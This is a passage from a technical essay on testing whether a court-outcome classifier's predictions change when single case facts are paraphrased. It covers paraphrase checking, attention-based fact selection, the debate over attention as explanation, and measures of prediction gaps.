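A tester can also limit paraphrases to a fixed list of word replacements. *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration* (2026), a study of search systems, reworded legal texts this way and left the words that decided the meaning unchanged. Only 194 of the 299 cases could be reworded safely, and the changes were mild. For the Court's cases, a similar list would leave "applicant", "the Government", "allegedly" and the names of procedures unchanged, and allow only replacements that appear elsewhere in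 the Court's judgments. Because the changes would be mild, the flip rate would probably be lower than with freer paraphrases, but any flip would be harder to attribute to style.

A tester could also vary the style on purpose. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), language models rewrote test questions in the writing styles of different invented people while keeping the meaning. A tester could pair each paraphrase in the Court's style with one in a different style and compare how often each kind changes the prediction. The two paraphrases should change about the same number of words. Otherwise, any difference could come from the amount of rewording instead of the style.

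Matching the number of words is practical only for light edits. *Compared to What?* (2026) tried to match paraphrases of medical questions to other edits in size. It succeeded in 196 of 200 cases when the other edit changed the patient's gender, which can require changing only one word. When the other edit rewrote half the text or more, matching was much less accurate, and every miss was a paraphrase that changed too little.

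### A checking protocol

The following steps order the checks from least to most effort. They combine methods from these studies, but no study has tested the whole sequence on the Court's cases.

1. Generate the paraphrases with at least two different models, and request each version separately. Include the surrounding facts in the prompt so that the model can keep terms consistent. Tell it to preserve names, amounts, dates, legal terms and words that mark a claim as a claim. Save every output, including the bad ones, with the prompt and the exact model version.

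2. Use a script to compare names, numbers, dates and negations. A mismatch should prompt a closer look, not automatic rejection, since the same date or amount can take more than one form. The script should also measure length. Kaliutau asked for rewrites within 15% of the original length, and 16 of 80 still fell outside that range.

3. Test entailment in both directions. If the original does not entail the paraphrase, the paraphrase may have added something. If the paraphrase does not entail the original, it may have left something out. Baral tested single sentences, while a case fact can have several, so it is worth comparing matching sentences as well as whole paragraphs. To choose the cut-off, use exact copies, paraphrases that lawyers have accepted and facts with planted errors, all from the Court's cases.

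4. Apply a checklist with a judge model that did not write the paraphrases. The instructions for human checkers in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) are a useful starting point. They name flipped negations, changed numbers or names, changes of tense or modality, reversed comparisons, swapped subjects and objects, and any other addition or omission that alters the claim. For case facts, add whether an allegation has become a finding, whether it is still clear who acted, and whether legal terms are intact. One clear change is enough to reject. Planted errors and known valid paraphrases will show how often the judge model is wrong in each direction.

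5. Have at least two lawyers review the paraphrases independently. They need the other facts and the complaints in the case, but should not see the predictions or know which fact had the most weight. A reviewer who knows that a paraphrase caused a flip may search it harder for faults, or may be reluctant to reject an interesting result. The lawyers should rate meaning and naturalness separately, as the checkers in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* did. If they correct a paraphrase, the tester should mark it as corrected and run it through the classifier again.

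Beauchemin and colleagues gave their law students 15 practice texts, feedback and up to five minutes per pair. At five minutes each, one lawyer would need 1,375 hours to review 16,500 paraphrases. In a large test, someone other than the reviewer can therefore select every paraphrase that changed the prediction and a random sample of the rest, then shuffle them before the review. The sample should include some paraphrases that the automatic checks rejected, to help estimate how many good ones the checks discard. In *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), a study of stereotypes in language models, native speakers judged both accepted and rejected pairs.

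6. Report how many paraphrases each step rejected, separately for each generator and for paraphrases that did and did not cause a flip. Report how often the lawyers agreed before discussing their answers, and give the flip rate with and without the paraphrases they disputed. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* did something similar with two entailment checkers, using the examples on which they disagreed to calculate error bars for its results.

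## Rewording a random fact and rewording the fact with the most attention

Fluri and colleagues chose which fact to reword in two ways. In the random-fact design, they picked a fact at random, which requires only the classifier's predictions. In the attention-selected design, they picked the fact with the largest attention weight, which requires access to the classifier's internals. Both designs used a sample of 500 cases from the test set, and each test reworded only one fact.

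### Choosing the facts

For the random-fact design, the researchers excluded some facts from the draw, then picked ten of the remaining facts from each case and used three paraphrases of each fact.

The researchers never picked the first fact of a case, which usually gives the applicant's date of birth and place of residence, because it is the same or nearly the same in every case. The classifier's 7,100 training cases include thousands of these openings in almost identical words, so a reworded one would differ from its training data. If the prediction then changed, the cause might be the unfamiliar opening rather than a general sensitivity to wording.

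They also excluded facts of fewer than 120 characters, or about 20 words, because these are harder to paraphrase. An invented example is "On 3 May 2010 the Court of Appeal dismissed the applicant's appeal." A paraphrase has to keep the date, the name of the court and the procedural term, which leaves almost nothing to reword. But a short fact can decide a case, as "The applicant died in custody on 12 June 2004" might, and the random-fact results don't cover such facts.

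In *Ivanova and Cherkezov*, which has 18 facts, at most 17 were eligible, so a draw of ten would cover more than half of them. In a case of average length, with 45 facts, it would cover less than a quarter. The paper does not say what happened in cases with fewer than ten eligible facts.

For the attention-selected design, the researchers used three paraphrases of the fact with the largest attention weight. They mention no filters for this design, so the selected fact could be short or the first one.

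| | Random-fact design | Attention-selected design |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Predictions | Predictions and attention weights |
| Facts reworded per case | 10 | 1 |
| Paraphrases per fact | 3 | 3 |
| Tests per case | 30 | 3 |
| Tests in total | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| Facts left out | First fact, facts under 120 characters | None mentioned |

Fluri and colleagues describe the attention-selected design as a form of adversarial testing, meaning a deliberate search for failures. It is a mild form because they used the model's internals to choose which fact to reword, but generated the paraphrases with the same kind of prompt as before. A determined adversary would also try many wordings of the chosen fact and keep the one that changes the prediction most.

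### What happened to the predictions

When a random fact was reworded, the classifier was very consistent. Some predictions flipped, but only where the original probability was close to 50%. The paper does not give a flip rate for this design or define "close".

With the most-attended fact, half of the "no violation" predictions flipped to "violation". Flips in the opposite direction occurred in 7% of cases.

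For each design, the paper has a scatter plot of the probability of a violation before and after the rewording, with the flips in red. If the classifier were perfectly consistent, every point would lie on the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal. A point's distance from the diagonal shows how much the probability changed.

The paper also shows two cases in which rewording a single fact flipped the prediction, with deleted words in red and added words in green. Readers can check whether these rewordings changed the meaning, but two examples are too few to show how many of the other flips came from valid paraphrases.

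The 50% figure applies only to predictions of "no violation", which the classifier makes in about a quarter of cases. If the 500 sampled cases resemble the whole test set, about 123 started as "no violation" and 377 as "violation". Half of 123 is about 62 flips, and 7% of 377 is about 26, for a total of roughly 88 flips in 500 cases, or 18%. If the 7% is instead a share of all 500 cases, which the paper's wording also allows, the total is about 97 flips, or 19%.

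It is also unclear how the researchers counted a case in which only some of the three paraphrases caused a flip. If they counted every case with at least one flip, and only one paraphrase caused a flip in each, a single paraphrase could have flipped as few as 17% of the "no violation" predictions.

### Average sensitivity and sensitivity at one point

The random-fact design estimates how often the prediction flips when one ordinary fact is reworded. The attention-selected design estimates this rate for facts chosen because they are likely to be influential. The two estimates can differ greatly for the same classifier, and both can be correct.

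Suppose a case has 40 eligible facts, and half of the paraphrases of one fact flip the prediction while no paraphrase of the other 39 does. Rewording a random fact then has a 1.25% chance of flipping the prediction. If the sensitive fact also has the largest attention weight, rewording the fact with the most attention has a 50% chance. The first figure is roughly the risk when a clerk tidies up a paragraph without thinking about the classifier. The second is more relevant if someone with a stake in the outcome can look for the sensitive paragraph.

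Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) propose a measure of average sensitivity that they call paraphrastic consistency. It is the probability that a model is right on both of two paraphrases of the same problem, or wrong on both. For a yes-or-no classifier, this is the same as the probability that the two predictions agree, because both paraphrases have the same correct answer. If the classifier predicts "violation" for a share θ of all paraphrases of a case, two paraphrases picked at random agree with probability

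θ² + (1 − θ)²

This is 0.82 when θ is 0.9, and it reaches its minimum of 0.5 when θ is 0.5. Fluri and colleagues instead compared each paraphrase with the original. That comparison is closer to what a user would notice, but it gives a special role to the original text, which the encoder had probably seen in training. Comparing the paraphrases with each other as well would help show whether the original wording behaves differently from the others.

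Rewording one random fact does not show what would happen if someone reworded the whole case. In the earlier example of 45 equally weighted facts, changing the evidence in one fact by a full unit moved the probability from 0.500 to about 0.506. If all 45 facts change by that much in random directions, the changes mostly cancel, and the log-odds typically move by about 0.15, enough to move the probability to about 0.54. If they all change in the same direction, perhaps because the classifier reacts to the paraphraser's style, the log-odds move by 1 and the probability rises to 0.73. A lawyer who describes a client's case in their own words rewords every fact, so a low flip rate for single random facts is weak evidence that the prediction would stay the same.

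Fluri and colleagues first tested a strong chess engine on random positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board should not change the evaluation. They then searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the positions that produce the largest inconsistencies. At the engine's strongest setting, this search found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. A targeted search like this finds bugs efficiently, but its failure rate is a poor estimate of how often the engine is inconsistent in an ordinary game.

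### Why the two headline results are hard to compare

The two designs differ in more than which fact is reworded, and those other differences also affect the number of flips. The results alone therefore don't establish that the most-attended fact is far more sensitive to rewording than an ordinary one. It may well be, since a larger weight magnifies any change in a fact's evidence.

The two designs differ in the number of tests per case. Suppose every rewording had a 1% chance of causing a flip, independently of the others. With 30 tests per case, 26% of cases would have at least one flip, but with three tests, only 3% would. Counting affected cases would therefore make flips look much more likely in the random-fact design, even though each rewording had the same effect. The difference would be smaller in practice, because tests on the same case start from the same probability and so are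 not independent. Counting flips per test instead of affected cases avoids this problem.

The denominators also differ. The 50% is a share of the "no violation" predictions, while the paper describes the random-fact result for all predictions. A proper comparison needs the random-fact flip rate for "no violation" predictions alone, which the paper does not report.

The filters on which facts can be reworded may matter most. Fluri and colleagues excluded the first fact from the random draw because rewording it would make the case too unlike the training data. If the classifier often gives the first fact the most attention, the attention-based design will often reword a fact that they had good reason to exclude.

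A rough calculation suggests that this is worth checking. If each case has 40 eligible facts, including the most-attended one, a random draw of ten includes that fact in a quarter of cases. About 375 of the 15,000 random tests would then reword a most-attended fact, and about 93 of those would start from "no violation". If the 50% result holds for these tests, between 15 and 46 should flip, depending on how the paper counted cases. Yet all the flips in the random-fact design started from a predicted probability close to 50%.

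At least two explanations could reconcile these results. The flips in the attention-selected design may also have started mostly near 50%, in which case the classifier was uncertain about many of its "no violation" predictions. Or the most-attended fact may often have been one that the random design excluded. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by listing, for each flip, the starting probability and the position and length of the fact.

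### A fair comparison within each case

A better comparison rewords two facts of the same case, one at a time: the fact with the largest attention weight and a control picked at random from the remaining facts of similar length. Both must pass the same filters, and the same model should paraphrase each the same number of times. Because both tests start from the same case, they start from the same probability, equally far from the decision threshold.

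The edits should also be about the same size. A long fact has more phrases to reword than a short one, and a paraphraser may change half the words in one fact and a tenth in another. The tester can generate several paraphrases of each fact and keep the pairs in which a similar share of words changed. The tester has to choose these pairs before anyone looks at the predictions, or they could end up keeping the ones that give the most interesting result.

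The analysis then uses the difference within each case. An invented example with 500 cases and one paraphrase per fact might give the following results.

| | Control causes a flip | Control causes no flip |
|---|---|---|
| Most-attended fact causes a flip | 15 | 60 |
| Most-attended fact causes no flip | 10 | 415 |

Rewording the most-attended fact flips the prediction in 75 of the 500 cases (15%), and rewording a random fact, the control, flips it in 25 (5%). The difference is 10 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 6.8 to 13.2 points. It comes from the 60 cases that flip only when the most-attended fact is reworded and the 10 that flip only when the control is, which gives (60 − 10)/500. The 15 cases that flip under both rewordings and the 415 that flip under neither don't affect the difference.

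If each fact has several paraphrases, the tester should first average the results for each fact, so that every case counts once. A common way to get a confidence interval for the difference is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws cases from the original sample, with replacement, and recalculates the difference each time. The tester should draw whole cases rather than individual tests, because 30 tests on one case contain less information than 30 tests on different cases.

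Without writing any new paraphrases, a tester could use the 2023 random-fact tests to check whether sensitivity rises steadily with attention or jumps only for the top fact. Those tests cover about 5,000 facts, each with an attention weight. The tester would plot the size of the gap against the weight, comparing each case only to itself.

### Rewording the decisive step of a log or the step before it

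Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, made a comparison of this kind outside law. They studied judge models that read the log of an AI agent's failed task and name the step that caused the failure. The logs came from an agent that plays a text game about household chores. Each log has 30 steps, and the benchmark's creators planted an error in one step. In one log, the agent is looking for a cellphone and decides that a CD will do.

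Xu and Gao tested whether the judges recognise the faulty step by its wording. They had the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro reword the agent's reasoning at that step in one version of each log, and at the step before in another. The model saw only the passage it was rewording, so it could not identify which step contained the error. The test used 285 of the 311 logs, because the other 26 had the error at the first step and so had no earlier step to use as a control.

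| | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original log | 174 (61.1%) | 167 (58.6%) |
| Correct with the faulty step reworded | 178 (62.5%) | 168 (58.9%) |
| Correct with the step before reworded | 169 (59.3%) | 166 (58.2%) |
| Difference between the two rewordings, in points (95% interval) | +3.2 (−0.4 to +7.0) | +0.7 (−2.5 to +3.9) |

Rewording the faulty step did not lower the judges' accuracy more than rewording the step before it, as it should have if the judges relied on the faulty step's wording. Both differences are slightly positive, and both intervals include zero. For GPT-4.1, the lower end of the interval is only 0.4 points below zero, so any additional loss of accuracy is likely to be very small. For Claude Sonnet 5, rewording the faulty step could still lower accuracy by up to about 2.5 points more than rewording the step before it.

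However, accuracy can hide changes in the answers. When the faulty step was reworded, GPT-4.1 named a different step in 44 of the 285 logs (15%). It went from right to wrong in 12, from wrong to right in 16, and from one wrong step to another in the remaining 16. Rewording the control changed its answer in 37 logs. Claude Sonnet 5's answer changed in 46 logs with each rewording, including a few unusable answers. A consistency test would count all of these changes. But since rewording the control produced nearly as many, they are poor evidence that the models are especially sensitive to rewording at the decisive step. Some changes may not be due to the rewording, because commercial language models can give different answers to identical input.

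The edits were similar in size, though not matched. The average passage grew by 3% to 4% at both steps, from 39.5 to 40.9 words at the faulty step and from 55.1 to 56.9 words at the step before, but the share of words changed may still have differed. The meaning was well preserved in the sample that people checked. They rated 56 of the 60 pairs as equivalent and 4 as slightly different. GPT-4.1 approved 569 of the 570 rewordings, but this is weaker evidence because it was also one of the judges under test.

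Xu and Gao ran the same comparison on a much simpler model, a classifier that scores each step separately, based on its words, and picks the step with the highest score. This model is closer to the legal classifier because it learned from labelled examples and produces a numerical score. Its margin is the score of the faulty step minus the highest score of any other step. The average margin was 3.67 on the original logs. It fell by 1.55 when the faulty step was reworded (95% interval 1.41 to 1.68) and by 0.27 when the step before it was reworded (0.21 to 0.33). The classifier still picked the right step in 273 of the 285 logs after the first rewording and in 282 after the second, so counting changed answers would have missed most of the effect.

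Part of that difference follows from how the margin works. Rewording the faulty step changes its score directly, while rewording the step before affects the margin only if that step is, or becomes, the closest competitor. Similarly, in court cases, the most-attended fact has more influence on the total by construction, so a tester should expect some difference from the control even if the encoder reacts equally to both rewordings. To separate the effect of attention from the encoder's reaction, the tester can also record how far each rewording moves the fact's encoding.

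Comparing rewordings detects reliance on wording and little else. Xu and Gao also trained two judge models on the benchmark's labels, and rewording the faulty step did not change the accuracy of either. But both models had learned a shortcut based on where the agent's written reasoning stops, which in the original logs is right after the error. When the researchers added harmless reasoning to the later steps, the two models' accuracy fell by 31 and 99 points.

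## Whether attention weight identifies the fact that matters

Fluri and colleagues describe the fact with the largest attention weight as the one that the model "considers most important", but a fact can be important in at least three senses. It can have a large attention weight inside the model. It can have a large effect on the prediction, which moves when someone rewords, replaces or deletes the fact. It can also be legally important, in that a lawyer would rely on it heavily to decide the case.

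The paragraph a lawyer would consider most important, the one with the most attention weight, and the one whose deletion most changes the prediction can be three different paragraphs. In *Ivanova and Cherkezov*, a lawyer would probably choose a paragraph about the Bulgarian court proceedings, because the Court objected that no tribunal had weighed the demolition against the applicants' personal circumstances. A classifier might give the most attention weight to the paragraph on Mr Cherkezov's heart attack, even though deleting that paragraph would change its prediction less than deleting the demolition order in paragraph 12.

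### Weight times change

The simplified classifier computes the log-odds of a violation by multiplying each fact's attention weight (aₖ for fact k) by its evidence (eₖ), summing the products, and adding a constant.

*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) gives the same structure, a weighted sum followed by a linear layer, as typical of text classifiers with attention. Suppose a paraphrase changes the evidence in fact k from eₖ to eₖ′ and every weight stays the same. The other terms cancel, which leaves

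change in log-odds = aₖ(eₖ′ − eₖ)

The example below starts from a predicted probability of 0.45 and raises the evidence in one fact by 2.

| | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds before | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Change in log-odds | 0.05 × 2 = +0.10 | 0.60 × 2 = +1.20 |
| Log-odds after | −0.10 | +1.00 |
| Probability after | 0.475 | 0.73 |

The same change in evidence flips the prediction at the larger weight but barely moves it at the smaller one. To move the prediction from 0.45 to the decision threshold, the evidence would have to rise by about 4 at a weight of 0.05, but by only about 0.33 at a weight of 0.60.

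A paraphrase usually changes the weight too, because the attention layer calculates it from the same encoding. Let aₖ′ be the new weight of fact k, and let m be the weighted average of the evidence in all the other facts. If the other facts keep their attention scores, their weights stay in the same proportions to one another, so m does not change. The full change is then

change in log-odds = aₖ(eₖ′ − eₖ) + (aₖ′ − aₖ)(eₖ′ − m)

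The added term is the shift in weight times the difference between the fact's new evidence and the average evidence of the other facts. Suppose the evidence for the fact with a weight of 0.60 rises from −0.5 to 1.5, and the other facts average −0.5. If the fact's weight also falls to 0.50, the added term is −0.10 × 2 = −0.2, and the new probability is 0.69 instead of 0.73. If its weight rises to 0.70, the new probability is 0.77. A paraphrase can also change the prediction without changing the fact's evidence, if the weight shifts and the evidence differs from the other facts' average.

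For small changes, the shift in a fact's attention weight aₖ is roughly aₖ(1 − aₖ) times the change in its attention score, so the shift is also tiny when the fact has little weight. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) proves a matching result for a classifier with one attention layer. The gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the encoding of one piece of text changes, has one term for the evidence and one for the shifting weights. Both terms are multiplied by the attention weight.

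### What would count as extra fragility

Selecting facts by attention would therefore tend to produce larger gaps than selecting them at random, even if paraphrasing changed the evidence in every fact by the same amount. A larger gap alone does not show that the classifier is unusually sensitive to how the most-attended fact is worded, although the flips are still a problem.

Extra fragility would mean that an edit of the same size changes the evidence in the most-attended fact more than the evidence in a control fact. Suppose the most-attended facts have a weight of 0.30 and the controls 0.02. If the weights stay fixed and the evidence changes equally, the gaps in log-odds should be 15 times as large for the most-attended facts. If they are 45 times as large, the evidence in those facts changed three times as much as in the controls, which the architecture does not explain. The comparison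 has to use log-odds because the same change in log-odds moves a probability of 0.50 much further than one of 0.95.

A tester with access to the model can also split each gap into its two terms by running the head once more with the reworded fact's encoding and the original attention weights. The change in output on that run comes from the new encoding, and the rest of the gap comes from the shift in weights.

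The real classifier may not follow the formula exactly. A self-attention layer normally calculates a weight for every pair of facts, and it may do so several times in parallel, once in each "head". Fluri and colleagues do not explain how they reduced these weights to one per fact. The choice of method can matter. Lopardo and colleagues note that averaging across heads and taking the maximum can give very different results.

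### Large weights with little effect

Deleting a fact shows why a large weight does not guarantee a large effect. If the remaining weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the formula gives

change in log-odds = aₖ(m − eₖ)

Deleting a fact with a weight of 0.60 has no effect if its evidence equals the average of the others, but deleting a fact with a weight of only 0.10 lowers the log-odds by 0.5 if its evidence is 5 above that average. That is enough to move a prediction from 0.55 to 0.43.

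Attention weights also have no sign, so they do not show whether a fact counts for or against a violation. Lopardo and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Every method they tried marked "questionable" as significant, but the attention weights could not show that it counted against a positive verdict. The attention weights also ranked "popular" as the most important word, which none of the other methods did.

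Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, measured how often large attention weights have large effects. They trained classifiers to sort questions by topic and predict review ratings. Their main models weighed the sentences of a text much as the legal classifier weighs the facts of a case. For each text, they set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others and ran the final layer again. They then repeated this with a randomly chosen weight.

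Across the four datasets, removing the largest weight changed the decision in 8% to 12% of texts where removing the random weight did not. The reverse happened in about 1% to 3%. So the largest weight is a much better guide than chance. But in 84% to 90% of texts neither removal changed the decision, even though these models typically weighed ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith think this is partly because the relevant information is spread out. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

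They also removed items one at a time until the decision changed, and compared removal by attention weight with removal by the gradient of the decision with respect to that weight. In the simplified legal classifier, the gradient of the log-odds with respect to a fact's attention weight is the fact's evidence, eₖ. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient order changed the decision sooner than the attention order in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. Ordering by the gradient times the weight, which corresponds to the fact's full contribution aₖeₖ, often did slightly better than the gradient alone.

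In models without such an encoder, ranking by attention did about as well as ranking by gradient or better. This is encouraging for the legal classifier, whose encoder does not mix information between facts. But Serrano and Smith did not test self-attention, and they warned that it might behave differently.

### The debate over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace reached a harsher conclusion the same year in *Attention is not Explanation*. According to Lopardo and colleagues, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not reliably agree with gradients or with the effect of leaving a word out, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the experiment behind the second finding changed the weights in a finished model without retraining the rest of it. They also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without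 being the only one.

The poor agreement between attention weights and other measures of importance is a problem for a rewording test, because the most-attended fact may not be the most influential one. Jain and Wallace used encoders that mix information across the whole text, though, which may explain part of the disagreement. Whether other weights could have given the same prediction matters little here, since the tester needs a fact that has a large effect in the model as it stands and can check this directly.

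Later work has not settled this question for all models. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to be optimistic that attention identifies the words that matter. In a model with one attention layer and a linear layer, training leads attention to favour words more strongly associated with one of the two labels. But the proof is for a model that learns its word encodings during training, whereas Fluri and colleagues left their encoder unchanged.

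*CVTA* (2026), a project on predicting irregular time series, repeated Serrano and Smith's removal test on a model of patient data. Removing the three variables with the most attention increased the prediction error, while removing those with the least had almost no effect. The paper concludes that attention faithfully indicates which variables matter in that model. This result doesn't establish the same for a legal classifier with a different architecture, but running the test on one would take little compute.

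Pawar and colleagues, whose classifier predicts which laws are relevant to a case, also defend attention as a partial explanation and check it by removing the most-attended sentences. Their model calculates separate attention weights for each law, so the top sentence for the right to a fair trial can differ from the top sentence for the right to private life. The classifier in the central experiment predicts only whether there was any violation, so its most-attended fact could relate to any of the complaints, or to none in particular.

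### What lawyers consider important

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what influenced the model, and plausible if it makes sense to people. An explanation can be one without the other. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports that supervised training can make attention more plausible without making the model less accurate. A developer might therefore train a classifier to put its attention weight on the paragraphs a lawyer would choose, but those paragraphs might not have the largest effect on the prediction.

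Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, examined both properties on the Court's cases. They trained a classifier based on LEGAL-BERT and used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract the passages, or rationales, behind its predictions. MaRC searches for a short selection of text that preserves the prediction by itself and whose removal weakens it. ISR scores words in several ways, including by attention and gradients, and keeps the passages whose removal changes the output most.

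A legal expert then judged the rationales from ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life. The expert saw only the extracted text and decided whether it supported a violation and whether it was enough to establish one. The ISR rationales did neither in nine of the ten cases, and the MaRC rationales did neither in seven.

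MaRC's rationales nevertheless scored well for faithfulness. They scored 0.61 on how well the extracted text preserves the prediction, compared with 0.25 for random text, and 0.78 on how much removing the text weakens the prediction, compared with 0.45. ISR did well on the second measure (0.62) but hardly better than random text on the first (0.28).

The expert's main complaint was that many rationales were unreadable. One ISR rationale was "agreement . 7 . on". The study is therefore weaker evidence about whole facts, because a test that rewords an entire paragraph never isolates such a fragment. A second expert, who selected passages by hand, mostly chose whole paragraphs or long parts of them. The methods may often have found the right paragraph but selected the wrong words from it.

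The study's automatic measures also give conflicting results about attention. The most-attended text did no better than random text on the two faithfulness measures. But when the classifier received only the most-attended text, its F1 score was 0.73, close to the 0.77 for full cases and far above the 0.51 for random text. Attention also performed best when the researchers removed the top-ranked words and retrained the classifier. Anyone who says that attention is or isn't faithful therefore needs to name the measure.

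Namazov and colleagues also found a problem in the 2019 dataset that Fluri and colleagues used. Of the 3,549 training cases labelled as having no violation, the Court had found no violation in only 652. More than 2,600 were wholly or partly inadmissible, meaning they did not meet the conditions for a decision on the merits. A classifier trained on these labels may have learned to recognise inadmissible complaints. It could then give a large weight to a paragraph about a missed deadline, for example, even if a lawyer assessing the alleged violation would focus on other facts.

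Lawyers don't fully agree with one another either. For *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023), two specialists in human rights law marked the relevant text in 40 of the Court's cases, separately for each article that the applicant relied on. Their agreement averaged 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was lower for the right to a fair trial (0.15), which has many parts, and for complaints that the Court's database did not list (0.09), which were usually secondary.

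The two lawyers agreed more on which text was relevant when they predicted different outcomes (0.34) than when they predicted the same one (0.23). Based on their feedback, they may have picked the same facts but interpreted them differently.

Agreement between the lawyers and six classifiers was lower still, at 0.09 to 0.12. Classifiers that also received the text of the relevant article made better predictions, but the words they emphasized were no closer to the lawyers' choices. Xu and colleagues compared individual words, which is a harder test than comparing paragraphs. Even so, a tester has little reason to assume that the fact with the most attention weight is the one a lawyer would choose.

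### Other ways to choose the fact

The best selector depends on the kind of importance the tester wants to study. The table gives the cost for an average case of 45 facts.

| Selector | What it measures | Access and cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest attention weight | Weight | Model internals, one run | Leaves out the evidence |
| Deleting each fact in turn | Effect of the fact's presence | Predictions only, 46 runs | Can miss facts that repeat each other |
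| Gradient | Effect of a small change | Model internals, one run and one backward pass | May be wrong for larger changes |
| Paragraphs marked by lawyers | Legal importance | Many hours of expert work | Lawyers disagree |
| Scores from a language model | Estimated legal importance | One request per case | May not match lawyers' views |

Deleting each fact in turn requires no access to the model's internals and shows which way each fact moves the prediction. For 500 cases of average length, it takes about 23,000 runs, which is manageable for a small classifier. But if two paragraphs report the same beating, deleting either may change little because the other remains. Deletion also finds facts whose content matters, but their wording may matter little. The effect of deleting a fact depends on how far its evidence is from the average of the other facts' evidence, while the effect of paraphrasing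 it depends on how much its evidence changes.

Gradients suit a rewording test better than attention weights do, because they measure how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in a fact's encoding. But in the simplified classifier, the first term of each fact's gradient is its attention weight times coefficients that are the same for every fact, so ranking facts by gradient size will often give much the same order as ranking them by attention. A paraphrase can also change an encoding by a large amount, in a direction for which the gradient predicts the effect poorly.

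Asking lawyers is the most direct way to learn which facts matter legally, but it is expensive. The expert part of Namazov and colleagues' study covered only ten cases and cost thousands of euros. A tester who can afford two lawyers should have both mark whole paragraphs as important to each complaint, and record where they disagree. The paragraphs both lawyers mark are the safest candidates.

A language model can produce a rough substitute. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored every fact in 200 of the Court's cases from 0 to 1 for how strongly it pointed to a violation. In one case, the national courts had rejected a man's paternity claim as too late without considering his reasons or the child's interests. Claude's scores for the nine facts in that case ranged from 0.56 to 0.97. The background paragraphs scored lower, and the last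 three, on the courts' refusal to consider those matters, scored highest.

These scores describe how a language model interprets the facts, so they cannot show which fact most affects a different classifier. Even in Saka's system, a fact's effect depended on how the scores were combined. A simple average gave 0.79, correctly favouring a violation, but a Bayesian formula gave 0.12 because it compared each score with the 90% violation rate in the training data. A fact scored at 0.70 therefore counted as evidence against a violation.

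Good predictions don't prove that the scores are legally sound, since a model based only on word frequencies ranked the 200 cases about as well as the two language models did. Before using such scores to select facts, a tester should compare a sample of them with lawyers' choices. The tester should also treat very low scores as important, because a fact that points strongly away from a violation can matter as much as one that points towards it.

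Selecting facts by both attention weight and the lawyers' marks can be more informative than using either alone. For example, a tester could pair heavily weighted facts that have similar weights, one that both lawyers marked as relevant and one that neither marked, and paraphrase each. If paraphrasing the unmarked facts flips predictions as often as paraphrasing the marked ones, the classifier is sensitive to the wording of facts that neither lawyer thought relevant, and a difference in weight cannot explain the result.

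## Measuring the gap between paired predictions

Each test produces two probabilities, one for the original case and one for the reworded case. Different ways of summarising these pairs can give different impressions of the same classifier. It is best to choose the main measure before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick the most striking one.

### Six measures and one small table

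The signed gap is the reworded probability minus the original one, so a positive gap means the prediction moved towards "violation". The absolute gap ignores the sign. The log-odds gap is the same subtraction after converting both probabilities to log-odds. The largest gap is the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities among all versions of a case, including the original. Fluri and colleagues used the largest gap in their forecasting experiment, where each question had an original and three paraphrases.

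The overall flip rate is the share of tests in which the predicted outcome changes. The flip rate by direction is the same share, calculated separately for cases that started as "violation" and cases that started as "no violation".

In this invented example, each of four cases has three paraphrases.

| Case | Original | Paraphrases | Mean signed gap | Mean absolute gap | Mean log-odds gap | Largest gap | Flips |
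|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.49, 0.48, 0.47 | −0.04 | 0.04 | −0.16 | 0.05 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.94, 0.92, 0.90 | −0.06 | 0.06 | −1.43 | 0.08 | 0 of 3 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.82, 0.70, 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.08 | +0.05 | 0.24 | 0 of 3 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.64, 0.43, 0.37 | +0.08 | 0.10 | +0.33 | 0.27 | 1 of 3 |

Case A has the smallest absolute gaps, but its prediction flips every time because the original prediction is just above the threshold. Case B's prediction never flips, but its log-odds change the most. In its last paraphrase, the probability of no violation rises fivefold, from 2% to 10%.

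In case C, one paraphrase raises the probability by 0.12 and another lowers it by 0.12, so the mean signed gap is zero. A mean signed gap near zero therefore shows only that the changes have no consistent direction. Across all four cases, the mean signed gap is −0.005, while the mean absolute gap is 0.07.

The flip rate depends on whether the tester counts tests or cases. The prediction flips in four of the 12 tests (33%), but two of the four cases have at least one flip (50%). Three flips go from "violation" to "no violation" and one goes the other way. The flip rate is still one in three in each direction, because nine tests started from "violation" and three from "no violation".

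*PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, counts a question as flipped if any paraphrase changes the yes-or-no answer. On a subset of 500 questions, the researchers also calculated how often two phrasings of the same question got different answers. The two measures correlated at 0.94 and ranked the models in the same order, so the choice between them may matter little when comparing models on the same paraphrases. It has more effect on the reported value, because adding a paraphrase can raise the largest gap or the share of cases with any flip but can never lower either.

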